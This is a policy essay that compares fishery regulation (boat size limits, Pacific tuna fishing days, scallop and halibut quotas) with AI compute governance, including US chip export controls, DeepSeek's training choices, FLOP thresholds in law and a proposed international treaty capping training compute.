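In Newfoundland and Labrador, the federal fisheries department limited the length of replacement boats in one class to 64 feet 11 inches and also capped their cubic capacity. Transport Canada, which is responsible for safety, had a separate threshold of 150 gross tons. Boats above it needed a yearly inspection and an approved stability assessment, while most boats below it needed only an inspection every four years.

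The *Ryan's Commander*, commissioned in 2004, measured 64 feet 11 inches and 149.41 tons. It capsized in a gale that September, about four months after entering service, and two of its six crew died. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M04N0086* traces part of the problem to the 150-ton limit. Fully enclosing the working deck would have added to the official tonnage and taken the boat over the limit, so the builder left the deck open at the stern, where it gave no extra buoyancy as the boat heeled. The wheelhouse and fishing gear sat a level higher, which raised the centre of gravity and exposed the boat to more wind.

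When it capsized, the boat could right itself only from angles below about 39 degrees, even before allowing for the wind. Investigators would normally expect more than 50 to 55 degrees for a boat of its size. They found that the desire to maximise capacity within the two sets of limits had harmed the design of some boats, including this one. Other causes they identified included a water tank meant to reduce rolling, missing ballast, and the lack of a full stability test.

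The problem continued after the accident. *Atlantic Canada's Marine Commercial Vessel Length and Licensing Policies* (2018), a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, describes owners adding platforms to the stern. The fisheries department did not count a removable platform as part of a vessel's length, but Transport Canada did, and safety investigators had linked such platforms to instability. Engineers Canada was still complaining in *Federal Regulations of Small Fishing Vessel Design* (2023) that some designs bypassed the purpose of the length rule.

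### Chips built to the export rules

American export controls on AI chips are the closest existing test of a compute limit, and the chip designer Nvidia responded to them much as boatbuilders responded to length limits. The controls rate a chip's processing power by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

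Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links and the same processing power. It later modified the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link speed test and relied on processing power. It also limited processing power per square millimetre, to stop customers from combining many small but powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the H20. The figures below are based on Nvidia's published specifications.

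| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Line it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | none |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 600 GB per second (2022) |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | none |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 600 GB per second (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | score of 2,400 (2023) |

The H20's score was 98.7 per cent of the level at which a chip of its density needed a licence. Its links returned to full speed once the rule no longer covered link speed. Its memory was also faster than the H100's. A model answering questions often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them, so the H20 was competitive with the H100 for some kinds of inference, though much worse for training.

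The 2023 rule still reduced what Nvidia could sell. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H20 was about one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a later chip from the same family as the H100. Owners could triple a hull's volume under a 58-foot limit, but Nvidia could not restore the lost processing power in a single chip because the rule limited processing power itself. Customers could only make up the difference by buying more chips. The 2022 rule was weaker because it exempted any chip that fell below either of two thresholds, and Nvidia chose the one that affected its customers less.

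American policy then changed direction several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a payment, which the law firm Pillsbury puts at 25 per cent. Under a rule of January 15, 2026, officials review such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be refused.

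The latest change concerns where the chips are and who uses them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on sales to data centres abroad. According to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), exporters would newly need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

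### How DeepSeek used its restricted chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed accounts of working with the H800. Its December 2024 technical report on the language model DeepSeek-V3 describes a training run that used 2,048 of these chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. The "experts" are spread over many chips, so the chips must constantly send one another data, which the H800 does slowly. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They scheduled the work so that chips calculated and communicated at the same time, and assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing communication. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory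 and time than the usual 16-bit ones.

A 2025 paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, connects some of these choices directly to the H800's slower links. For example, the engineers avoided a common method of splitting each layer of the network across chips because it requires a lot of communication. Judging by the 20 processing units, the workaround used up to 15 per cent of each chip, although an unrestricted chip would have needed some of those units too.

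The H800 had slow links but the H100's full processing power, so DeepSeek-V3 shows how engineers coped with poor communication between chips but provides little evidence about coping with a shortage of FLOP. The training run was small, however, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. This estimate uses a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, with 14.8 trillion tokens.

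Ordinary algorithmic progress could account for most of that saving. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 6.8 in that time. DeepSeek-V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so its engineers probably beat the trend somewhat. But the training run is not good evidence that export controls made Chinese developers unusually efficient. The 2.788 million chip-hours also exclude earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek points out.

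### Why the gap has stayed small

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from its capabilities index that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The index combines many public benchmarks, and developers may tune their models to do well on those, so the gap in practical work could be larger.

A seven-month lag is compatible with a serious shortage of compute. If training compute grows by 4.1× a year and algorithms improve by 3×, effective compute grows by about 12× a year, or 4.3× in seven months. A Chinese developer with equally good algorithms could therefore be seven months behind while using less than a quarter of the compute. The controls may have reduced compute substantially but delayed each capability only modestly.

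Epoch AI's average also has no baseline. It begins after the first controls took effect, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. At least six explanations for its size are compatible with the evidence:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers may get more from each FLOP. DeepSeek's publications support this to some extent, but American developers can read them too.
- **Stockpiles.** Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for about a year and can go on using them. This advantage shrinks as frontier training runs outgrow the old chips.
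- **Rented compute.** The November rule suggests that American officials thought this mattered, but it does not establish how much compute Chinese companies rented.
- **Distillation.** Chinese developers can catch up by training on the answers of American models.
- **Smuggling.** Some restricted chips reach China illegally. By its nature the quantity is uncertain.
- **Domestic chips.** CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese suppliers would have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. It also reports that the government was encouraging companies to avoid American chips. A share of the market is not a share of computing power, though, and Chinese chips could be slower.

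These explanations have different implications for a compute cap. Greater efficiency would weaken any cap. Rented and domestic chips weaken an export control but would count towards a cap on the compute each developer uses. Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, so a better definition of a restricted chip would not fix it.

The export controls never capped total compute and restricted only some of the competitors, so they are not a test of whether a cap on the total would work. They do show that a manufacturer can redesign a product within weeks when the rule measures a feature it can reduce with little loss, and that a rule on purchases does not cover compute that companies rent.

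### Has anyone sized a training run to a legal threshold?

The legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP resemble Canada's 150-ton line more than its length limit, because developers may exceed them but then take on extra duties. The question is whether any developer has trained a smaller model to avoid those duties.

The public record cannot settle whether AI developers keep training runs just below regulatory thresholds. Ansari notes that the regimes in Europe, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The Alaskan evidence came from a register of boats and their lengths. The equivalent for AI would be a list of training runs with accurate FLOP counts, in which suspiciously many fell just below a threshold.

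Even a cluster of training runs just below a legal threshold would not necessarily show that developers were avoiding it, because they choose the size of a run for many reasons. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the high returns on further training after the initial run. Someone who saw only the compute totals might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had used less for legal reasons.

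Developers should be most likely to trim a training run to stay under California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold when the planned run is only slightly above it. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give up half its compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, that is equivalent to losing 7.6 months of progress. A company competing for the lead is unlikely to accept that loss to avoid publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. A developer planning 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP would lose only about 16 days. Heavier duties would make trimming more attractive.

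Developers could also stay under a threshold without giving up capability, for example by fine-tuning later or by spreading a run across reporting boundaries, as Ansari mentions. California counts fine-tuning and the European Commission can designate smaller models, which reduces the benefit of these tactics. Raising a threshold would still leave an incentive to stay under it. Ansari cites a recommendation to move the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would relieve developers now just above 10²⁵ but give those near 10²⁶ a reason to trim their compute.

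When several laws use the same threshold, staying below it becomes more valuable. Kapp lists crab, cod and sablefish fisheries that adopted limits of 58 or 60 feet after the salmon rule. Boats under 60 feet were also exempt from carrying federal observers, so the owner of a 58-foot boat could avoid several burdens with one design. The 10²⁶ threshold has likewise spread from the American executive order of 2023 to state law.

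### Regulating companies instead of models

One proposed remedy is to attach legal duties to the company rather than to each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested that a company's spending on AI research and development could trigger the duties. A company could not then avoid them by keeping one training run small or dividing the work among several models, because the duties would cover everything it did.

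In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht supports rules of this kind as part of a broader shift from regulating AI products to regulating the inputs and organisations behind them. Product rules can miss a model that a company uses only internally, although losing control of such a model is among the most serious risks. Leicht concedes that lighter supervision of particular uses would allow some preventable harm, such as scams.

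The main objection is that a company's size is an indirect measure of danger. DeepSeek's official training run cost about $5.6 million at the company's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A company far below any plausible spending trigger could afford such a run, and it could start from published methods or an existing model. But a large company that trains only modest models would have to comply.

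Owners could also restructure a company to stay below a threshold, either by splitting it into several firms or by classifying some research spending as something else. California guards against splitting by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. But a revenue threshold could still miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model before selling anything.

Most of California's duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid them by falling below either one, as a chip could under the 2022 chip rule. Applying the duties to developers that exceed either threshold would prevent this, but it would also cover large companies with ordinary models and small companies with a single large model.

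## When effort limits have held

Some effort limits have lasted for decades without the stock declining as the tiger prawns did. *Effort rights‐based management* lists nearly thirty past and present schemes that limit fishing days or the amount of gear, such as traps and hooks, from Estonian coastal nets to Hawaiian swordfish lines. Several of these fisheries later switched to catch quotas, but others have kept their effort limits, and in a few of those the stock has held steady or grown.

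### Selling days to the tuna fleet

Eight Pacific island countries, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), control much of the western Pacific's tuna waters. Under their Vessel Day Scheme, they limit the total number of days purse seiners can fish each year, divide the days among themselves and sell them, largely to foreign fleets.

PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) sets out the rules. A day in a member's waters counts as a fishing day unless the operator successfully claims that the vessel did not fish, and searching for fish counts as fishing. Each fishing day uses up one and a half days of allowance for a vessel longer than 80 metres and half a day for one shorter than 50 metres. Vessels must report their position at least every hour. Countries can trade days with one another but cannot save unused days for the next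 year. A country that exceeds its allowance by 100 days or more loses 120 per cent of the excess from the following year's allowance.

The scheme has shown little sign of creep. *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026), submitted jointly with the PNA's own office, reports that vessels in PNA waters set their nets just under once per fishing day throughout 2008–2024. Neither catch per set nor catch per day trended upward over the long term. Catch rates could also have stayed flat if better technology had offset a shrinking stock, but the latest assessment estimates that the spawning stock of skipjack, the main species, has been fairly stable since about 2010.

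The conclusion depends on that assessment. Hamer and Teears also divided the catch per day by the estimated stock, which gives a rough measure of catchability, and found no upward trend in PNA waters. With the previous assessment, from 2022, the same measure had risen by about 2 per cent a year, which would add up to 37 per cent between 2008 and 2024.

The timing of the scheme probably helped. From 1990 to about 2007, the catch per set around floating objects rose clearly as fleets adopted drifting rafts that attract tuna and carry satellite buoys. When the scheme began, these rafts were already the main floating objects that fleets fished around. Later buoys with echo sounders seem to have added less than expected, and access fees made it costly to follow a raft from one country's waters into another's.

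The stock has held steady under the scheme, but the clearest gain has been in government revenue. Saving Seafood's *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016) reports the PNA's statement that the islands' revenue had risen by more than 500 per cent in six years. This revenue comes from selling access and doesn't include vessel owners' profits. It also depends on tuna prices and bargaining. Officials heard in March 2026 that the key tuna stocks were healthy and that the scheme was maintaining its revenue, according to PNA (2026).

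The regional fisheries commission, WCPFC, also told the PNA countries to hold purse-seine effort to 2010 levels, and separate limits covered fishing on the high seas. The governments have a direct reason to enforce the limit on fishing days, because days sell for more when they are scarce. They also gain when the region has too many boats, because owners then compete harder for days.

### Scallops and Faroese cod

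The US Atlantic sea scallop fishery is a stronger case of recovery. Since 1994, regulators have limited boats' days at sea, capped most crews at seven and required dredges with larger rings, which let small scallops escape. The crew limit is effective because crews cut the meat from the shells by hand at sea, which limits how many scallops a boat can process in a day even if a bigger dredge brings up more.

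Landings rose from about 12 million pounds of meat in 1998 to more than 60 million in 2004, and revenue also rose strongly. Both the stock and the owners' profits almost certainly improved.

The limit on days was only one reason for the fishery's success. In December 1994 regulators also closed large areas of seabed, mainly to protect groundfish such as cod. Murawski, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *Large-scale closed areas as a fishery-management tool in temperate marine systems*, found that scallop biomass inside the closed areas rose 14-fold by 1998. Scallops move little, so those inside a closed area stay there and grow until regulators reopen it. *Effort rights‐based management* calls the fishery comparatively successful and credits the area rules as well as the limit on days.

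The groundfish fleet in the same region also had a limit on days at sea, but regulators initially allowed too many days. Most of that fleet later moved to catch shares.

The Faroe Islands designed their 1996 scheme more carefully. Scientists sorted the fleet into 11 groups of similar vessels and estimated how much of the stock each group removed per day. Owners could trade days. They could also fish for three days in offshore areas for each day of their allowance, which drew boats away from the inner grounds. The government also restricted mesh sizes and closed some areas.

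Even so, by the mid-2000s the cod stock was far smaller than when the scheme began, and assessments by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea put fishing mortality above the government's target. Natural conditions contributed, so the decline alone does not show that limits on days fail. Still, the Faroes' record on cod does not support their reputation as a model of effort management.

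### What made the better schemes work

Effort limits are especially common in trap fisheries, partly because owners have few substitutes for traps. The number of traps and their time in the water are fairly closely related to the share of the lobsters or crabs that a fleet removes. Fishers can also see whose traps are where.

Even limits on traps leave some room for substitution, so regulators have limited several inputs together. This can protect the stock, but it can be expensive. Four Australian rock lobster fisheries moved from tradable traps to catch quotas, and *Effort rights‐based management* says the main reason was the expense of ever more input rules rather than a failure to control total effort. But it attributes Tasmania's 1998 switch to effort creep.

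Some schemes build the tightening into the rules, so it does not need a new political decision each time. In the Falkland Islands squid fishery, managers convert each vessel's entitlement into days using an estimate of that vessel's catchability. An owner who makes a boat 10 per cent more effective therefore gets about 9 per cent fewer days. In the US lobster fishery, regulators apply a "conservation tax" by cancelling some of the traps in every transfer.

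Trading fishing days usually raises profits because better operators buy out worse ones, but it can also loosen the limit. Suppose two boats have 100 days each, and one catches 50 per cent more per day than the other. If the better boat's owner buys the other boat's days, effective effort rises by 20 per cent, although the total number of days has not changed.

When regulators tighten a limit on fishing days, the same boats have fewer days to share. Idle boats cost their owners money and give them a reason to lobby for more days. Buybacks can relieve this pressure, as in the Northern Prawn Fishery. The problem gets worse if new boats can keep entering. Under a scheme that began in 1977, Iceland cut each vessel's days every year but did not limit the number of vessels, so the cuts had to offset new boats as well as better ones.

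All of this is easier with few participants. In the Falklands, one government holds the fishing rights and leases them to a limited number of companies, and all of them gain if the fishery is more profitable. These conditions don't guarantee success. The Faroes had tradable days, several kinds of rules and a small fleet, but still lost much of their cod.

### Catch limits and effort limits under uncertainty

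Regulators rarely know exactly how large the stock is or what its catchability is. The better type of limit depends largely on which of the two they know less well.

Under a catch limit, the fleet removes a share of the stock equal to the permitted catch divided by the size of the stock, so an error in estimating that size changes the share. Under an effort limit, the share equals catchability times effort, so it does not depend on the size of the stock.

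Suppose managers want the fleet to take 20 per cent of a stock. They believe the stock is 100,000 tonnes and that each vessel-day removes a hundred-thousandth of it, so they can allow either a catch of 20,000 tonnes or 20,000 vessel-days of fishing.

| What is actually true | Share taken under the catch limit | Share taken under the effort limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are right | 20% | 20% |
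| The stock is half as large | 40% | 20% |
| Catchability is 50% higher | 20% | 30% |
| Both errors at once | 40% | 30% |

*Efficiency of catch and effort quotas in the presence of risk* (Danielsson, 2002) and *Output versus input controls under uncertainty* (Yamazaki, Kompas and Grafton, 2009) use formal models to compare effort limits with catch limits. According to *Effort rights‐based management*, these and related studies find that effort limits do better when most of the uncertainty is about the stock, and catch limits do better when most of it is about catchability. Yamazaki and colleagues also found that the choice depends on how much weight the regulator gives to profits, the stock and avoiding risk.

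Effort limits suit squid and shrimp fairly well. Both are short-lived and their numbers vary greatly from year to year, so a catch limit based on last year's estimate can be badly wrong. Catch limits are safer for a long-lived species with many age groups, because its numbers change more slowly.

Effort limits lose part of their advantage if fish remain easy to find as they become scarce. This can happen with fish that gather in schools, because boats still find the remaining schools. If the catch per day is proportional to the square root of the stock, for example, a stock that falls to a quarter of its size still yields half the old catch per day, so the same number of days removes twice the share of the stock.

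Errors about catchability also affect catch limits, since unnoticed creep leads scientists to overestimate the stock.

Martin Weitzman proposed a third instrument, a fee on each tonne of fish brought ashore, in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (2002). He showed that a landing fee does better than a catch quota when the main uncertainty is the number of fish, because fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer.

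For example, suppose a tonne of fish sells for $1,000, and catching it costs $40 million divided by the remaining stock in tonnes. A regulator who wants to leave 80,000 tonnes in the sea charges a fee of $500 per tonne caught. When 80,000 tonnes are left, catching another tonne costs $500, so the cost and the fee together equal the price and the fleet stops fishing. If the season begins with 100,000 tonnes, the fleet takes 20,000. If it begins with only 90,000, the fleet takes 10,000, whereas a fixed quota of 20,000 tonnes would have left just 70,000 in the sea.

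But the regulator must know prices and costs. If fish sold for $1,200 a tonne, the same fee would let the fleet reduce the stock to about 57,000 tonnes. Weitzman's result is therefore a strong argument for fees where the main uncertainty is about biology, but a weaker one where it is about markets.

### Stock and catchability in AI

In AI, algorithmic efficiency corresponds to catchability. The counterpart of the fish stock is less obvious, but it is probably the danger that a given amount of effective compute creates, which depends on how near current methods are to a dangerous ability. Nobody knows this well, and that uncertainty might seem to favour an input limit, as uncertainty about the stock does for squid.

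That conclusion does not follow, because the two regulators have different targets. A fishery regulator usually wants the fleet to take a certain share of the stock, so the size of the stock cancels out under an effort limit. An AI regulator wants to keep danger below an absolute level:

danger = r × A × C

In the equation danger = r × A × C, C is compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and r is the danger per unit of effective compute. A regulator who caps C can still misjudge the danger by misjudging r or A, so a compute cap lacks the main theoretical advantage of an effort limit.

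Uncertainty about A is also far greater than uncertainty about catchability in most fisheries. The estimates of algorithmic progress cited earlier imply that A could be anywhere from 3 to 60 times higher after a year. By the fisheries reasoning, such uncertainty favours an output limit if regulators can measure output in time. The case for capping compute depends on output being hard to measure before training.

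A fee on compute would not solve the problem the way Weitzman's fee does, because his relies on fishing getting more expensive as the stock approaches its target level. Training does not become unprofitable because a model is approaching a dangerous level.

### A proposed limit on training, chips and research

The most detailed proposal to cap compute combines several limits, much as the more successful fisheries did. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. The treaty would last, possibly for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely.

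The draft has three levels of control on training:

- It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance. Inspectors from both countries would be present, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

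States would also have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how owners used the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI models. The draft also provides for tracking new chips from the factory onwards, making use of the fact that few companies supply them.

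Finally, the draft restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models of that size to be safe with 2025 algorithms and it left a margin for some progress. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

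Part of that margin is probably already gone. If algorithms have improved by 3× a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 can achieve what took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. That is more compute than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### How AI compares with the better fisheries

The draft treaty meets some of the fisheries conditions better than existing compute rules do. It limits training, hardware and methods, so a developer who cannot train a larger model has fewer legal ways to get more from a smaller one. It also begins with two governments that have great influence over the supply of chips and the leading developers.

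It is much less certain whether developers have good substitutes for compute. Estimates for research range from no substitution to very easy substitution. The restrictions on research are in effect an attempt to use the law to make substitution harder.

Tradable allowances would be risky in AI. A fishery regulator cares mainly about the fleet's total effort, so it may not matter which boat uses a given day. But a cap on training is meant to prevent any single run from becoming too large. If ten developers each held a tradable allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP, one of them could buy the other nine and train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Trading would make sense only for total compute, with a separate limit on each run.

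Buybacks are less necessary for chips, because owners could still earn money by running existing models on them, though Scher and colleagues mention that the US government might take chips for public use and compensate the owners. A larger problem is that companies that have invested in expectation of better models would lose future business.

The enforcers' incentives also differ. Pacific governments earn more when they keep fishing days scarce, whereas the United States and China would give up economic and military advantages by limiting AI compute. In return they would face lower risk, but so would countries outside the agreement. To attract those countries, the draft reserves legal access to advanced chips for members.

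The PNA can also correct a country's mistake by deducting days from its allowance for the next year, but permitting less training next year would not undo a dangerous model.

### Lowering the cap

If algorithms kept improving, a cap on compute would have to fall quickly to stay equally strict. The next table assumes that they improve 3× a year and lowers the proposed limit to match. It also shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would take to reach the lowered limit. Scher and colleagues calculate the starting figure of two years by assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed.

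| Years of progress | Equally strict cap (FLOP) | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | under 3 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Lowering the legal limit would therefore not be enough. Regulators would also need to monitor smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Fishery managers don't have this problem when they cut the number of fishing days, because the boats are as visible as before.

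The regulator also needs a way to decide how far to lower the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should meet regularly and use broad tests of capability. When a new model matches an older one with less compute, the panel would lower the cap. If the compute needed for a given score fell by 60 per cent, for instance, the panel could cut the cap by the same proportion. Falklands managers do something similar when they adjust fishing days for a vessel's catchability.

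The method works only if the panel sees the best techniques. If a developer discovered a much better algorithm and kept it secret, the official estimate would not change. The approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would give inspectors some evidence of progress, but those runs could use only methods the regulator already knew about.

The treaty's decision rules could also slow the cuts. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto. A schedule of automatic cuts, like the conservation tax on lobster traps, would make a veto less harmful, because the cap would keep falling unless both countries agreed to stop it.

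### Research restrictions and gear rules

Restricting research into training methods limits how much capability a developer can get from each FLOP, much as restricting dredges or nets limits how much a boat can catch in a day.

The treaty's list of approved techniques is stricter than an ordinary gear ban because a new technique is illegal in monitored training until the regulator permits it. With a gear ban, the regulator has to notice each new net design and ban it too. Inspectors would read the code before a training run began, as an officer might examine a net before a boat left port.

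Fishing gear is easier to control than algorithms in other ways. An officer needs to inspect only the boats in one fishery, and a better net invented elsewhere does no harm there unless a boat carries it. An algorithm can spread as a short description, and someone could use it on a hidden cluster in another country. Monitoring of chips would also miss much of the research, since about a quarter of the innovations in the earlier study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took negligible compute.

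The treaty would therefore monitor people as well. Officials could interview researchers, track their employment and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Monitoring so few people is conceivable, but it is far more intrusive than measuring a dredge.

The legal boundary would also be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model may improve a general-purpose one too. Officials would have to judge many cases individually. US secrecy rules for nuclear research already cover some privately created information, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A broad ban on publishing AI methods would probably face a similar constitutional challenge.

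### How the agreement could fail

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a treaty. Many chips could end up in places that inspectors cannot find or enter. Smugglers may leave no sales records, governments may stockpile chips before a ban, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres. Even a country that has declared all its chips would struggle to prove it to a rival.

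Developers could also split a large training run across many small clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing the permitted cluster size again, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Each of these measures would make the regime more intrusive, and a skilled developer might still disguise the traffic.

Research could also continue in secret, in a state programme or in a country outside the agreement. If AI systems did the research, interviews with human researchers would reveal much less. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running partly because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI development substantially. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development a year later, which makes that assumption doubtful. A treaty signed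 now would probably need to control some uses of existing models as well as training.

Barnett considers some of these failures reversible. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that someone has learned to fool. The spread of untracked hardware would be hard to reverse, and published algorithms and dangerous models would be almost impossible to take back. This is a reason to act before the important advances occur. The tuna fishery offers some support for acting early, since much of the creep there came before the Vessel Day Scheme. But an early treaty would also impose its burdens before governments could be sure the danger justified them.

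Those costs could be very large. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. It would also give governments powers over chips and researchers that an authoritarian leader could abuse. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more dangerously.

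That argument depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a 10 per cent risk of extinction is realistic may accept almost any economic cost, while someone who thinks the risk is tiny will see a costly ban on valuable research. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would cost much less but would not limit anyone's training.

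## Catch quotas and what they require

Many fishery regulators who could not control fishing by limiting boats and days eventually limited the catch instead. They often began by setting a total allowable catch for the whole fleet. Later, sometimes after decades, they divided that total into individual quotas, so that each owner knew before the season began how much the boat could land. If the quotas are transferable, owners can also sell or lease them. American writers use the wider term "catch shares", which includes shares held by groups, such as Alaska's pollock cooperatives.

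Individual quotas mostly end the race for fish that continues under a total catch limit, but it is much less certain that they also leave more fish in the sea.

### Halibut seasons

Pacific halibut live off Alaska and British Columbia. In 1923 Canada and the United States agreed to set up a joint commission to conserve the stock. According to Munro's *The Effect of Introducing Individual Harvest Quotas Upon Fleet Capacity*, economists generally think the commission had done this reasonably well by 1980. But the commission did not control the size of the fleet.

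By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to a few brief openings, which fishermen called derbies. Pacific halibut openings could last less than 24 hours, and regulators fixed the dates in advance, so crews sometimes fished through fierce storms (Boyce, 2004, *Instrument choice in a fishery*). Alaska introduced individual quotas in 1995 after 14 years of deliberation, according to *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026). The season has since lasted about eight months.

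British Columbia went through the same change a few years earlier, and Munro gives the figures year by year.

| Year | Rules | Season (days) | Active boats | Catch (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Total limit and boat licences | 65 | 333 | 5.7 |
| 1985 | Same | 22 | 363 | 9.6 |
| 1990 | Same | 6 | 435 | 8.6 |
| 1991 | Individual quotas | 214 | 433 | 7.2 |
| 1993 | Quotas become transferable | 245 | 351 | 10.6 |
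| 1996 | Same | 245 | 281 | 9.5 |

In 1990 the fleet landed about 1.4 million pounds per day of the season, 16 times as much as in 1980, although the number of boats had risen by only 31 per cent. Each boat was landing far more per day, partly because owners had hired more crew, improved their gear and fished for longer each day. Halibut may also have become easier to find.

Individual quotas ended the race to fish. In their first year, the season lengthened from 6 days to 214, although almost all the boats were still fishing. For the first two years, owners could transfer a quota only by selling the boat and its licence, and the fleet barely shrank. After owners were allowed to trade quotas separately in 1993, 80 boats left within a year.

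Some of those boats probably kept fishing for other species. Halibut had provided only about a third of the fleet's earnings in 1990, and most owners also held licences for fish such as salmon or herring. Munro warns that boats leaving a quota fishery can worsen overcapacity in fisheries where boats still race to catch fish.

### Why a successful limit attracts more boats

*A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use* (Homans and Wilen, 1997) explains why a limit on the total catch shortens the season. In the model, regulators choose a catch that keeps the stock safe, then make the season just long enough for the existing fleet to take it. Owners add boats as long as another boat would be profitable. A larger fleet takes the catch faster, so regulators shorten the season again, and this continues until boats only break even.

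A simplified version shows where this process stops. Suppose each boat lands h tonnes a day, fish sell for p per tonne, and a boat costs v a day to run and f a year to own. Boats break even when the season lasts T days, where

T = f / (p × h − v)

Under a total catch limit, the fleet grows until the season is just long enough to pay for owning a boat. If a boat lands one tonne a day, worth $3,000, and costs $1,000 a day to run and $40,000 a year to own, it breaks even after 20 days. With a limit of 10,000 tonnes, the fleet grows to 500 boats, which make no profit. Fifty boats could take the same catch in 200 days and make a combined profit of $18 million.

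Suppose the limit lets the stock recover, and each boat then lands two tonnes a day. The break-even season falls to 8 days. If the regulators also raise the total catch to 15,000 tonnes, the fleet grows to about 940 boats.

In the unregulated fishery that Gordon described, newcomers eventually stop arriving because fish are scarce. A successful total catch limit keeps fish plentiful, so newcomers keep arriving until the season is too short. Homans estimated an earlier version of the model for North Pacific halibut in *Modeling regulated open access resource use*. In the simulations, regulation led to more fish and larger catches than open access, but also to a larger fleet and very short seasons.

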